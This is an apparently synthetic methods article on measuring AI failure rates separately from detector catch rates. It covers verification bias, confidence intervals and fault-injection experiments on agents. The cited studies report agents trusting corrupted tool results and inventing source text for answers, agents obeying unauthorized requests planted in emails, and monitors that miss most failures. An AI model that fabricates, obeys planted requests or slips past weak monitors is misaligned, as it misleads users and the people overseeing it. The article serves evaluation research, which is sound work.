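# Separating how often a language model fails from how often a detector catches it

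## Failure rate, true-positive rate and flag rate

Evaluating a language model usually produces more output than evaluators can read. A single evaluation of an agent, a model that calls tools and acts over many steps, can produce thousands of long records. Evaluators therefore rely on detectors, which are programs that flag records that seem to contain a particular bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user or claiming to have finished an unfinished task. A detector can be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input) or a second language model acting as judge.

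If a detector flags 5% of a model's runs, the model may seldom misbehave and the detector may catch nearly every case, or the model may misbehave half the time and the detector may miss most of it. In the first case the model may be fit for use, but in the second the detector needs repair before anyone relies on it. Telling these cases apart requires also measuring how often the model fails and how often the detector catches a failure when one occurs.

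### Outcomes and rates

A run is one complete attempt by a model at a task. Its trace records the reasoning text, the tool calls and their results, and the final answer. A failure is the behaviour that the detector is meant to find, and its definition must not mention the detector. If deception were defined as whatever the detector flags as deception, the detector would catch every case by definition.

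Someone has to determine, without using the detector, whether the failure occurred. The reference label records the best available judgement. It might come from a human reader, a check of the database the agent was supposed to change, or an experimenter who planted a fault and knows where it is. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, call the detectors they audit "instruments, not ground truth". Reference labels can also be wrong, and their errors carry over into any rate computed from them.

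Comparing the detector's output with the reference label gives four possible outcomes for a run.

| | Failure occurred | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the run | hit | false alarm |
| Detector does not flag it | miss | correct silence |

"Positive" always means that the failure occurred. It says nothing about whether the detector responded. Five rates follow from the counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Other names |
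|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (π) | (hits + misses) ÷ all runs | base rate, prevalence |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | recall, sensitivity |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences) | one minus specificity |
| Flag rate (q) | (hits + false alarms) ÷ all runs | |
| Precision | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | positive predictive value |

Published terms vary, sometimes confusingly. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors of misbehaviour, reports a miss rate, which is one minus the TPR. In garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, part of the documentation for a tool that probes language models for vulnerabilities, a "hit" is any response that contains the failure, whether or not the detector caught it. A detector can therefore miss a hit in garak's terms, which would be a contradiction in the terms of the table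 above.

### One equation with three unknowns

The flag rate follows from the other rates by counting. Take N runs. The failure occurred in πN of them, and the detector flags a share TPR of those, which makes πN × TPR hits. In the remaining (1 − π)N runs nothing went wrong, and the detector flags a share FPR of them anyway. Adding the two kinds of flag and dividing by N gives

**q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR**

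Rearranging gives q = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR). The difference TPR − FPR is Youden's J. The flag rate goes from the FPR when the model never fails to the TPR when it always fails, a change of J. If J is zero, the detector flags failed and unfailed runs equally often, so the flag rate doesn't depend on how often the model fails.

An evaluator who has only the flag rate, q, knows one of the four quantities in this equation. If q is 5% and there are no false alarms, the equation holds when π = 5% and the TPR is 100%, but also when π = 50% and the TPR is 10%. If false alarms are possible, π could also be zero, with an FPR of 5% and every flag mistaken. This last case is plausible because developers often set a detector's threshold so that it flags a fixed share of good runs. A detector tuned to a 5% FPR will flag about 5% of the runs of a model that never fails.

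Detectors that flag the same share of runs can have very different TPRs, so the flag rate alone doesn't show how well a detector works. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false successes, which are runs that an agent closes as though the task were done when it has failed. It compared a lightweight text classifier with the best of its language-model judges on the same runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When each flagged 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes (95% interval 63–80%) and the judge caught 13% (8–17%). When each flagged 5%, the classifier caught 51% and the judge caught 6%.

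*AutoMonitor-Bench* found that the monitors it tested had high miss rates and low false-alarm rates on sycophancy and bias. Such monitors produce few flags, so anyone who used the flag rate to measure the model's conduct would underestimate how often it fails.

The problem gets worse when we compare two models. A detector can have quite different TPRs on different models. Suppose its FPR is 2% on both models, but model A fails in 40% of its runs and the detector catches half of those failures, while model B fails in 20% of its runs and the detector catches 98% of those failures. For 1,000 runs of each model, the counts are as follows:

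| Per 1,000 runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 400 | 200 |
| Hits | 200 | 196 |
| Misses | 200 | 4 |
| False alarms | 12 | 16 |
| Correct silences | 588 | 784 |
| Flagged runs | 212 | 212 |

The detector flags 21.2% of runs for both models, although A fails twice as often as B. Reviewing all 424 flagged runs would not reveal this difference, because about 94% of A's flags and 92% of B's are correct. A reviewer would think well of the detector and see no reason to prefer B. The difference is in the 788 unflagged runs for each model, which include 200 failures for A and 4 for B.

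### Flags divided by all runs

A common error is to divide the number of flags by the number of runs and call the result a detection rate. For both models above, this gives 21.2%, although the true-positive rates are 50% and 98%. The result is a valid flag rate, but it doesn't measure how well the detector works, because most of the runs in the denominator contained no failure to detect.

The same division is sound if every run in the denominator contains what the detector is meant to find. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) reports a "detection rate" for monitors that look for conflicts between a higher-priority instruction and a lower-priority one. A "positive" here is a conflict in the prompt, whether or not the model goes on to fail. Every example in the splits used for this rate contains a known conflict, so the detection rate is a true-positive rate, as the paper points out.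 The paper also counts parse errors and absent outputs as misses; dropping them would have raised the rate. It reports unnecessary warnings on examples without a conflict as a separate figure, which is slightly more lenient than a false-positive rate because it excludes warnings that a judge considered defensible caution.

If the paper had pooled the two sets, the flag rate would have depended on the share of examples with a conflict. A monitor that catches 80% of conflicts and never raises a false alarm would flag 80% of examples if all of them had a conflict, 40% if half did, and 8% if one in ten did.

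### What changes when failures become rarer

The TPR is a share of failed runs and the FPR is a share of the others, so neither depends by definition on how many failed runs there are. Precision does. It is the hits as a share of all flags:

**precision = π × TPR ÷ q**

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses this formula with the flag rate written out in full. Its method guarantees a minimum TPR and a maximum FPR, from which the paper derives a minimum precision. That minimum depends on the failure rate, π, so it can't be calculated from the guaranteed error rates alone.

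*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers and sometimes stop before the job is done, with no error and a fluent closing message. The detector scores how far a run departs from known successful runs, with a threshold set to flag about 10% of the successful ones. It caught 63.2% of the failures. Its precision on the test set was 0.978, but 144 of the 165 runs in that set (87%) had failed, so almost any flag would land on a failure. With the same TPR and FPR, precision falls to 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and to 0.06 if 1% do.

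If 1% of 1,000 runs fail, the detector catches about 6 of the 10 failures and raises 99 false alarms. When the failure rate drops from 5% to 1%, the flag rate falls only from 12.7% to 10.5%. A stricter threshold, with a 5% FPR and a 57.6% TPR, raises precision somewhat, to 0.38 when 5% of runs fail and 0.10 when 1% do. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a monitor like theirs should rank runs for human review rather than replace that review, which seems right given these numbers.

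Scores built from precision have the same weakness. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and garak uses it to rank its detectors and give them verbal grades. Naagarajan and Streif's detector has an F1 of 0.768 on their test set, which would be "good" on garak's scale. The same detector would have an F1 of about 0.36 ("poor") at a failure rate of 5% and about 0.11 ("critical") at 1%.

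The TPR is also independent of π only if the mix of failures stays the same. It is an average over the failures in the test set, and some kinds are much easier to catch than others. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a judge that caught all 21 cases of goal drift, where an agent strays from its task, but only 18% of cases of context corruption, where the information it works from has gone bad. That judge would have a TPR of about 92% if nine in ten failures were goal drift and the rest were context corruption, and about 26% if the proportions were reversed. A change that makes failures rarer may well change which kinds remain, and then the old TPR no longer applies.

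### How much a small count can support

These rates are all proportions estimated from a limited number of runs, often very few, because the TPR uses only the failed runs and the FPR only the successful ones. Of Naagarajan and Streif's 165 runs, 144 failed and 21 succeeded. Their published rates correspond to 91 of the 144 failures caught and 2 false alarms among the 21 successes.

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion p̂ from n trials is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For a false-positive rate of 2 out of 21, it runs from −3% to 22%, even though a rate cannot be negative. The interval can also contain the true value less often than 95% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that it does so only 79% of the time for a true proportion of 0.5% and a sample of 592. They recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys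 interval for samples of 40 or fewer.

The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson introduced in 1927, consists of all the true values that a standard significance test would not reject given the observed count. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

**(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

The interval's lower end cannot fall below zero, which NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, singles out as an advantage. For 2 false alarms in 21 runs, the interval goes from about 3% to 29%. For 91 hits in 144 failures, it goes from 55% to 71%. The width of the first interval leaves precision uncertain. At a failure rate of 5% and a TPR of 63.2%, more than half of the flags would be right if the FPR were 3%, but only about one in ten if it were 29%. The false-alarm interval is only a rough guide because Naagarajan and Streif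 set the threshold on those same successful runs, and 21 runs are too few to fix a 10% threshold precisely in any case. The formula also assumes independent runs, so ten attempts at one task provide less information than ten attempts at different tasks.

According to the rule of three, if an event did not occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. This is because an event with probability p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of not occurring in n trials, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. The approximation is good for n above about 30. If reference labels show no failures in 60 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%.

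That bound applies to whatever the evaluator counted. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, gives the rule of three for trials that report no harmful events, and also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting such events were. If the evaluator uses a detector instead of reference labels and it flags none of 60 runs, the bound puts the flag rate below about 5%. Correctly flagged failures make up π × TPR of all runs, so that product is also below about 5%. If the detector catches one failure in ten, the model could be failing in about half its runs.

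## From test condition to flag: where a run drops out

An evaluator sees a failure in a detector's output only if the run gives the model an opportunity to fail, the model fails, the trace shows the failure, and the detector flags it. Runs drop out at each of these four steps, and an evaluator who only counts flags can't tell where.

The share of runs that get through is a product of four rates, each taken over the runs that passed the steps before it:

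**caught failures ÷ all runs = exposure × failure when exposed × visibility when failed × detection when visible**

Exposure means that a run contains the condition that gives the model an opportunity to fail, such as a misleading email or a tool that returns a wrong result. Suppose that, out of 1,000 runs, 800 contain the condition (80%), the model fails in 200 of those (25%), the trace shows the failure in 180 of those (90%), and the detector flags 90 of those (50%). The detector then correctly flags a failure in 9% of all runs (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09).

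The first two factors multiply to give the failure rate, π = 20%, and the last two give the TPR, 45%. A developer who tests the detector only on failures that are plain in the trace would measure 50% and overstate the TPR slightly. If a second model were exposed in 40% of runs and failed in half of those, the detector would also catch failures in 9% of all runs, even though this model fails twice as often when exposed. The product leaves out false alarms and runs that would have failed without the trigger.

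| Step | Example | How a low value appears | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 80% | The model seems to resist a condition it never met | Log whether the condition reached the model |
| Failure when exposed | 25% | The model seems to behave well, and does | Obtain reference labels for exposed runs |
| Visibility when failed | 90% | Careful readers of the trace also find nothing | Compare the trace with a planted fault or the final state of the files |
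| Detection when visible | 50% | Readers find failures in unflagged traces | Run the detector on traces with known, visible failures |

### A calculator that sometimes lies

Adeniji and colleagues ran an experiment in which most of these steps can be checked. Eight models solved school-level arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a public dataset, with the help of a calculator. Each calculator call had a 15% chance of returning a wrong result. In a wrong result, a whole number was off by one or two or had two adjacent digits swapped, and any other number was off by 5%. The prompt told the models to use the calculator and didn't mention that it could be wrong.

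Each model attempted 500 problems twice, with different random faults each time, giving up to 1,000 usable traces per model. The log records what the calculator should have returned and what it actually returned. To check the fault injector, the experimenters replayed every recorded tool call from its random seed, and all the results matched the originals.

### Exposure

A planted fault has no effect if the model never encounters it. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) assigned a corrupted tool result to 248 runs on mathematical problems, but it reached the agent in only 221. They excluded the other 27, in which the agent never called the tool. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that 55 of 450 runs meant to contain a fault received none. In 29 of them the agent called no tool, and in 26 an intermittent fault never occurred. Counting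 such runs as successes would overstate how well the agents handle faults.

Models can differ a lot in exposure, meaning how often they encounter the hazard being tested. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted hazards in emails, texts and other records that an agent might read during a task. One hazard was a request from someone with no authority to change the task, such as a contact asking for a different password from the one the user chose. With all the hazards present, Qwen3 235B went against the user in this way in 34% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 55%. But the request reached Qwen in only 55% of its runs, compared with 95% for Sol. In the runs where the request reached the model, the rates were 56% for Qwen and 57% for Sol.

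Most of the apparent difference in conduct therefore came from how often the models met the planted requests. Across the 16 models, those that completed more tasks in a clean environment also met more of these requests, with a correlation of 0.97. An evaluator needs both the 55%, for deciding whether to deploy Sol, and the 57%, for working on making the model refuse. The 55% matters for deployment because an agent that reads more will also meet more bad requests in real use.

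I would not, however, treat the near-tie among exposed runs as proof that the two models are equally obedient to strangers.

The runs in which Qwen found the request may differ from those in which it did not, for instance in task difficulty. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from tool faults, warns that a comparison restricted to exposed runs can't establish cause, because exposure arises after the run has begun and depends partly on what the agent does.

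The calculator experiment has a version of the same problem. Each call has a 15% chance of a fault, so the chance that a trace contains at least one fault is 56% with five calls and 96% with twenty. Models make more calls when they struggle or loop, so a disproportionate share of the traces with faults were going badly anyway. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model that looped most, accuracy was about 26 points lower in traces with a fault than in traces without one.

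Adeniji and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing traces according to the first calculator call alone. Whether that call is corrupted is determined at random, before the model can influence the number of calls. Nemotron's accuracy was 87.7% after a clean first call and 79.3% after a corrupted one, a gap of 8.4 points. Later calls could still be corrupted in both groups, so this gap measures the effect of a bad first result, not of an unreliable calculator as a whole. The gap was 5.2 points for Gemma 4 31B, with an interval that just includes zero, and 53.9 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

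Some failures require more than one condition. To say that an agent ignored contrary evidence, for example, an evaluator must know that the agent saw the evidence in time. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a tool that reported a successful change to a flight reservation when nothing had changed. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report. In 57 of those, it never saw anything that contradicted the report, and in another 27 it saw the contradiction only after it had first used the false information. In the remaining 17, the agent had the evidence beforehand and relied on the report anyway.

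The counts that He and colleagues give for each model add up to 57 runs with timely evidence. The models ignored that evidence in 17 of the 57, so the rate was 30%. They relied on the false report in all 84 runs without timely evidence, and in 72% of runs overall.

An exposure log can also miss exposures. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) looked for the point at which an attack first reached an agent. Among the runs where the search found no such point, the benchmark still labelled the attack successful in 181 of 452 runs with attacks carried by service responses, and in 267 of 755 with attacks carried by local files. Excluding all the runs with no detected exposure would have discarded many real failures.

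### Values used and values replaced

For each corrupted result in the calculator experiment, a rule searched the next 30 steps and the final answer for the wrong value and the true one. If the wrong value reached the answer, or appeared without the true one, the rule classified it as used by the model. If the true value appeared instead, the rule classified the wrong value as replaced. An event is decidable if the trace contains enough for the rule to classify it as one or the other.

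A replacement was "quiet" if the model neither repeated the calculation nor wrote any of 19 phrases that suggest it had noticed a problem. A separate rule counted re-checks, meaning traces in which the model called the calculator on an expression it had already calculated.

| Model | Bad value used, of decidable events | Quiet replacements | Traces with a re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 of 460 (9%) | 260 (57%) | 62 |
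| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 of 385 (11%) | 138 (36%) | 128 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 of 602 (3%) | 254 (42%) | 160 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31 of 387 (8%) | 87 (22%) | 182 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 of 317 (4%) | 58 (18%) | 148 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23 of 237 (10%) | 201 (85%) | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 23 of 1,006 (2%) | 101 (10%) | 278 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 of 159 (63%) | 59 (37%) | 0 |

Llama used the bad value in 63% of decidable events and Mistral Large 3 in 10%, but the two models look similar when judged by re-checks, which appear in 6 Mistral traces and no Llama traces. In 201 of 237 events, Mistral simply carried on with the right number. It repeated only 2 of its 261 corrupted calculations, so the re-check rule could have found at most 2 of its 214 recoveries.

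Suppose an evaluator used the absence of a re-check to detect misplaced trust in the calculator. For Mistral, this detector would flag nearly all of the 23 events in which the model used a bad value, and at least 212 of the 214 in which it did not, so its Youden's J would be close to zero. The detector would correctly identify missing re-checks, but Mistral mostly recovers from wrong calculations without repeating them.

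Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi saw the same thing in their mathematical agents, some of which recomputed an answer without mentioning the error. They therefore treat the rate of explicit detection as a lower bound on correction. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, found the opposite mismatch in data-analysis agents, which sometimes checked a result but still adopted the wrong answer when the tool kept returning corrupted data.

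These are counts of events, and one looping trace can contribute dozens. Nemotron used the bad value in 2% of decidable events, but in 6.4% of traces with at least one decidable event. The per-trace figure better measures how often a run goes wrong.

### When the model can't redo the sum

In a chemistry task, five of the models had a search tool for molecules, a tool that retrieved molecular properties, and the same calculator. Many of the 280 questions asked for differences between energies. A model can often do school arithmetic without help, but it can't easily work out a molecule's energy from memory. Each tool call again had a 15% chance of going wrong.

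The models used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 decidable events (97%) and repeated only 2 of 718 corrupted lookups. When the first retrieval was wrong, every model's accuracy fell to 2–4%. Mistral used the wrong retrieved value in 159 of 172 events. Its re-check rate was close to zero on both tasks, but it usually recovered on arithmetic and almost never did on lookups, and only the record of which value it used distinguishes the two cases.

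Across these five models, the share of decidable events in which the model used a wrong calculator result rose from 10.8% on arithmetic to 63.1% on chemistry, and no model repeated a corrupted calculation. The numbers and the faults differed between the tasks, so Adeniji and colleagues claim only that the share rose, not by how much. Still, a checking rate measured on easy arithmetic is a poor guide to what a model will do with laboratory data.

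Search faults had less effect. The four models that searched regularly used a wrong molecule in only 10–21% of decidable events. They often bypassed the bad search result without noticing it, because they gave the molecule's name directly to the retrieval tool. Those events didn't test the models' vigilance, even though the fault had reached them.

The kind of fault also mattered in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which tested four agents in 2,100 runs with broken tools. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. Agents gave such answers up to 38% of the time when a tool returned partial data, but tended to admit failure when a tool refused outright. Changing the mix of faults could therefore change the failure rate even if the model stayed the same.

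### What the trace leaves undecided

Sometimes neither the true value nor the wrong one reappears in a form the rule can detect. In a pilot with 30 problems per model, the rule left 12 of 17 events undecided for gpt-oss-20b and 56 of 155 for Nemotron. Adeniji and colleagues then extended it to cover values inside longer expressions and values restated in prose. On the same traces, with the models' behaviour unchanged, the undecided events fell to 2 for gpt-oss-20b and 6 for Nemotron.

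An undecided event is missing data, and counting it as "no failure" lowers the failure rate without justification. *AgentFaultBench* reports missing outcomes separately and gives bounds on the success rate by counting none of them as successes, then all of them. The same method works for failures. Of Mistral's 261 corrupted calls, 24 were undecidable, so its rate of using the bad value was between 9% (23 of 261) and 18% (47 of 261). For gpt-oss-20b in the pilot, the range would have been 71 percentage points wide before the revision and 12 afterwards.

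In some cases a better rule could recover the answer from the existing trace, but in others the trace contains too little information. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an inadequate record and a weak method can produce the same score, so a developer can't tell from a low score alone which to improve.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a model used to extract values from the datasheets of electronic components. A software setting had blocked its tool calls, so it never opened the documents. It still gave correct values, and it invented source text to go with them. These runs passed a check of the answers, and the problem was visible only in the log of tool calls.

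Ye and Lin then built a detector that reads this log. It raised no flags on 207 clean extractions and caught all 50 planted faults. By the rule of three, its false positive rate on similar, independent extractions is probably below about 1.5%. The 50 catches are much weaker evidence about recall, because the planted faults withheld exactly the tools whose absence the detector looks for. Ye and Lin say that its recall is 100% by construction, and that they have not measured how well it does when a model calls its tools and still gets the answer wrong.

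### Runs that were cut off

A run that stops early may never reach the point where the failure would occur. On the chemistry task without any planted faults, gpt-oss-20b scored 52%. In many traces the server returned the model's tool call as plain text, so the tool never ran. The server handled only 53% of the traces correctly, and on those the model scored 97%. Multiplying these two rates gives roughly the overall score. An evaluator who saw only the overall score would have blamed the model for a fault in the serving software.

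Server errors removed 340 of Mistral's 1,000 arithmetic traces, so its figures above come from the remaining 660. In 319 of the 340, the error came before any tool output, so the corrupted results can't have caused it. This protects the comparison between clean and corrupted calls, but the remaining 660 traces may not contain the same mix of problems as the full set.

Runs that hit the step limit are harder to classify, since the model itself may have caused the slowness or got itself stuck. Nemotron answered 83.1% of all arithmetic problems correctly, but 95.3% of those for which it produced an answer. It hit the step limit in 79 traces and stopped without an answer in 49. Both percentages are legitimate, but the first counts problems without an answer as failures and the second excludes them.

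Benchmarks disagree on what to do with such runs:

| Benchmark | Technical faults | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarks as Software* | Removed, about 27% of trials | Graded on the work left behind |
| *SpecPath* | Excluded and reported as attrition | Counted as failures |
| *PAST-Bench* | Crashes score zero | Score zero |

The first row describes *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analyzed the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench and found that 11.8% of the graded timeouts were passes. *SpecPath* (2026), a test of coding agents, retries some provider failures before excluding them, so that a lost connection doesn't count against the agent. *PAST-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, doesn't rerun crashed episodes.

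Scoring a timeout as zero is defensible if the question is whether the agent finishes its work within a budget. It makes less sense for a behaviour such as lying in the final answer, because an agent that never gives a final answer has no chance to lie in it. Counting that run as honest would lower the failure rate, and counting it as a lie would raise it. It is safer to report the run as censored and show how far the rate could move.

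### How well people agree on the labels

One of the experimenters reviewed 90 traces from the pilot. For re-checking, 81 of the reviewer's labels could be compared with the detector's, and 67 (83%) agreed. But Cohen's kappa was only 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most traces contained no genuine check, so a detector that nearly always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer most of the time.

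In the published counts, the reviewer found genuine checks in 6 traces, and the detector caught 4 of them. It also wrongly flagged 12 of the other 75 traces, usually because a looping model had repeated a calculation. If the target behaviour is a genuine check, the detector's TPR is 4 in 6, with a Wilson interval from about 30% to 90%, and its FPR is 16%. Only 4 of its 16 positive labels were right. The reviewer had chosen the traces and could see the automatic labels, so these rates may not hold for the full set.

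Two more annotators, who didn't see the automatic labels, read 40 randomly chosen traces. They agreed with each other on re-checking in 30 of them, again with a kappa of 0.29. The problem is therefore partly the concept of re-checking itself, since people who read the same trace don't reliably agree on whether the model verified anything.

They did better on the more concrete question of which value the model had carried forward. In a separate set of 60 fault events, they agreed on this in 32 of the 35 events that both could judge. They agreed less often on whether a replacement was quiet (24 of 42). Against their labels, the quiet-replacement flag was right 75–87% of the time and found an estimated 50–71% of cases. Mistral's count of 201 is therefore approximate, while its 10% rate of using bad values depends on a judgement that people make more consistently.

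All the detectors in this experiment came from the experimenters' own software, and nobody hand-labelled the chemistry traces. Results can also change between runs. When gpt-oss-20b attempted 432 arithmetic problems a second time under identical conditions, using a setting meant to remove randomness from its output, 34 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

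## Finding the failures a detector missed

Experimenters who plant wrong calculator results know where each one is, but the evaluator of a deployed agent doesn't know in advance which runs failed. To count the failures the detector missed, the evaluator has to look for them among the runs the detector did not flag.

### Where reference labels come from

The most dependable labels usually come from an outcome check, in which a program compares what the run produced with what the task required. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models admit to wrong answers in Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. A program evaluates each expression exactly, so the wrong answers are known before any detector searches the text for an admission. Outcome checks are less useful for failures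 that don't change the outcome, such as a false claim to have double-checked a correct answer.

Planting faults also gives firm labels, but only for the planted faults. If a detector flags a different, real error in the same run, the labels count that correct flag as a false alarm. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of language models that judge answers based on retrieved documents, people reviewed 25 supposed false alarms. The judge had found another error in 22 of them, the label was wrong in 2, and 1 was unclear.

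Human readers can recognise failures that no rule anticipated, but they are slow and miss things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) compared annotators' routine labels, made in batches of more than 10,000 texts, with an expert's later corrections. For eight of the nine labels, the annotators were right in over 90% of the cases they marked, but they often found only about half of all cases. The expert reviewed only texts on which the annotators and a language model disagreed, so the annotators' recall over the whole collection was probably higher.

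A second language model can read every run, but it is another detector whose error rates also have to be measured. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports F1 scores of only 24–32% for reviewers that were different models from the one whose work they checked. The paper attributes 9.4% of these reviewers' false positives to their training data, most often because the reviewer dismissed a feature or tool as non-existent, though nobody validated that classification.

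### Verification bias

Suppose a detector flags 40 of 1,000 runs. People read those 40 and confirm that 30 contain a failure, and nobody reads the other 960. The evaluator now knows of 30 failures, all of them flagged, so the calculated true-positive rate is 100%. It would be 100% for any detector that caught at least one failure, however many it missed. The false-positive rate calculated from the same 40 runs is also 100%, because every harmless run that people read had been flagged. The evaluator can determine only the detector's precision from these runs, and it is 75%.

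Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors often perform a definitive test such as a biopsy only on patients whose screening test was abnormal, so they seldom learn about the cancers that the screening test missed. Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias*, warned that leaving out the unverified patients can seriously bias the results. They derived corrections that each depend on an assumption about how doctors select patients for verification.

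Verification bias can make a test that misses many cases and raises few false alarms appear to do the opposite. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients, 100 of whom have an abnormal scan. Of these 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a TPR of 91%, and raised false alarms for 25 of 60 healthy patients, an FPR of 42%. Applying each group's biopsy results to all its patients gives about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones. The TPR is then 57% and the FPR 9%.

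Pooling several detectors and reading everything that any of them flagged does not remove the bias. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine selections of papers for a literature review, some made by people and some by language models. Nobody checked every paper that had been left out, and a later run with GPT-5.4 retained 13 papers that none of the four original workflows had put forward. The paper points out that the usual recall calculation leaves out any case that all the contributing workflows missed.

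### Reading a sample of the unflagged runs

The remedy is to read some of the runs that the detector did not flag. For the 1,000 runs above, it takes four steps:

1. Read all 40 flagged runs. They contain 30 failures.
2. Draw 120 of the 960 unflagged runs at random and read them with the same care. They contain 3 failures.
3. Scale up. Each run in the sample stands for 960 ÷ 120 = 8 unflagged runs, so the detector missed about 24 failures.
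4. Calculate the rates from the completed table.

| | Failure | No failure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not flagged | about 24 | about 936 | 960 |
| All | about 54 | about 946 | 1,000 |

The TPR is 30 ÷ 54, or 56%. The failure rate π is 54 ÷ 1,000, or 5.4%, and the FPR is about 1%. With H confirmed hits, U unflagged runs, and k failures found in the u unflagged runs that people read, the general formula is

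**TPR = H ÷ (H + U × k ÷ u)**

This is the Begg–Greenes correction for the case in which people read every flagged run. Skipping the scaling and dividing the hits by all the failures found would give 30 ÷ 33, or 91%. Although only 2.5% of the unflagged runs failed, those failures make up 44% of the total.

The scaling assumes that the 120 runs resemble the 840 that nobody read, and drawing them at random is the simplest way to make that likely. If the evaluator had instead picked unflagged runs that looked suspicious, the sample would contain a higher proportion of failures than the rest, and the estimate of 24 would be too high. According to the medical review *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the proportions among verified patients are a fair guide when the test result alone decides who gets verified, but not when doctors also act on other information. Evaluators who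 run several detectors can apply the correction separately to each combination of flags. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes versions for two and three screening tests.

Flagged and unflagged runs also need to be read equally carefully. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a trial of a lung scan in which 131 patients had normal or near-normal results. Of these, 57 had the standard examination of the arteries, and doctors judged the other 74 by a different standard. Using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look both more sensitive and more specific than it is. An evaluator would make the same mistake by reading the flagged runs closely and searching the rest for keywords.

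### An estimate that depends on three runs

The estimate of 24 missed failures comes from only three runs. The Wilson interval for 3 failures in 120 runs goes from about 0.9% to 7.1%, which is 8 to 68 of the unflagged runs. The TPR could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 79%, and π from 3.8% to 9.8%. All of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged side, because people read every flagged run. One failure more or less in the sample changes the result considerably:

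| Failures found in the 120 | Estimated misses | TPR | π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 8 | 79% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 16 | 65% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 24 | 56% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 32 | 48% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 40 | 43% | 7.0% |

If the sample had contained no failures, the estimated TPR would have been 100%. But by the rule of three, up to 2.5% of the unflagged runs, again 24 runs, could still have contained a failure. The sample would therefore have ruled out only a TPR below about 56% and a failure rate above about 5.4%.

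Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published medical studies. One study of a cervical cancer test had 435 participants, of whom 122 had the definitive examination, and reported a corrected TPR of 100%. It found no missed cases, and a single one would have cut the TPR to 70%. The estimate was much more stable in a study of heart disease that found 32 missed cases. The TPR there was 65%, and it would have risen only to 68% with 25 missed cases or fallen only to 62% with 40.

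They warn that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when there are few missed cases. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed data, can't help if those data contain no missed cases. They suggest planning a large enough random sample of patients with negative tests, although this would mean biopsies for people with no sign of disease. Sampling is easier for evaluators of language models, because reading another trace takes time but harms nobody. If evaluators read 480 of the 960 unflagged runs and found 12 failures, the TPR would still be 56%, but its interval would shrink to about 42–69%, or somewhat narrower because half of the unflagged runs would then have labels.

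### Reading more where failures are likelier

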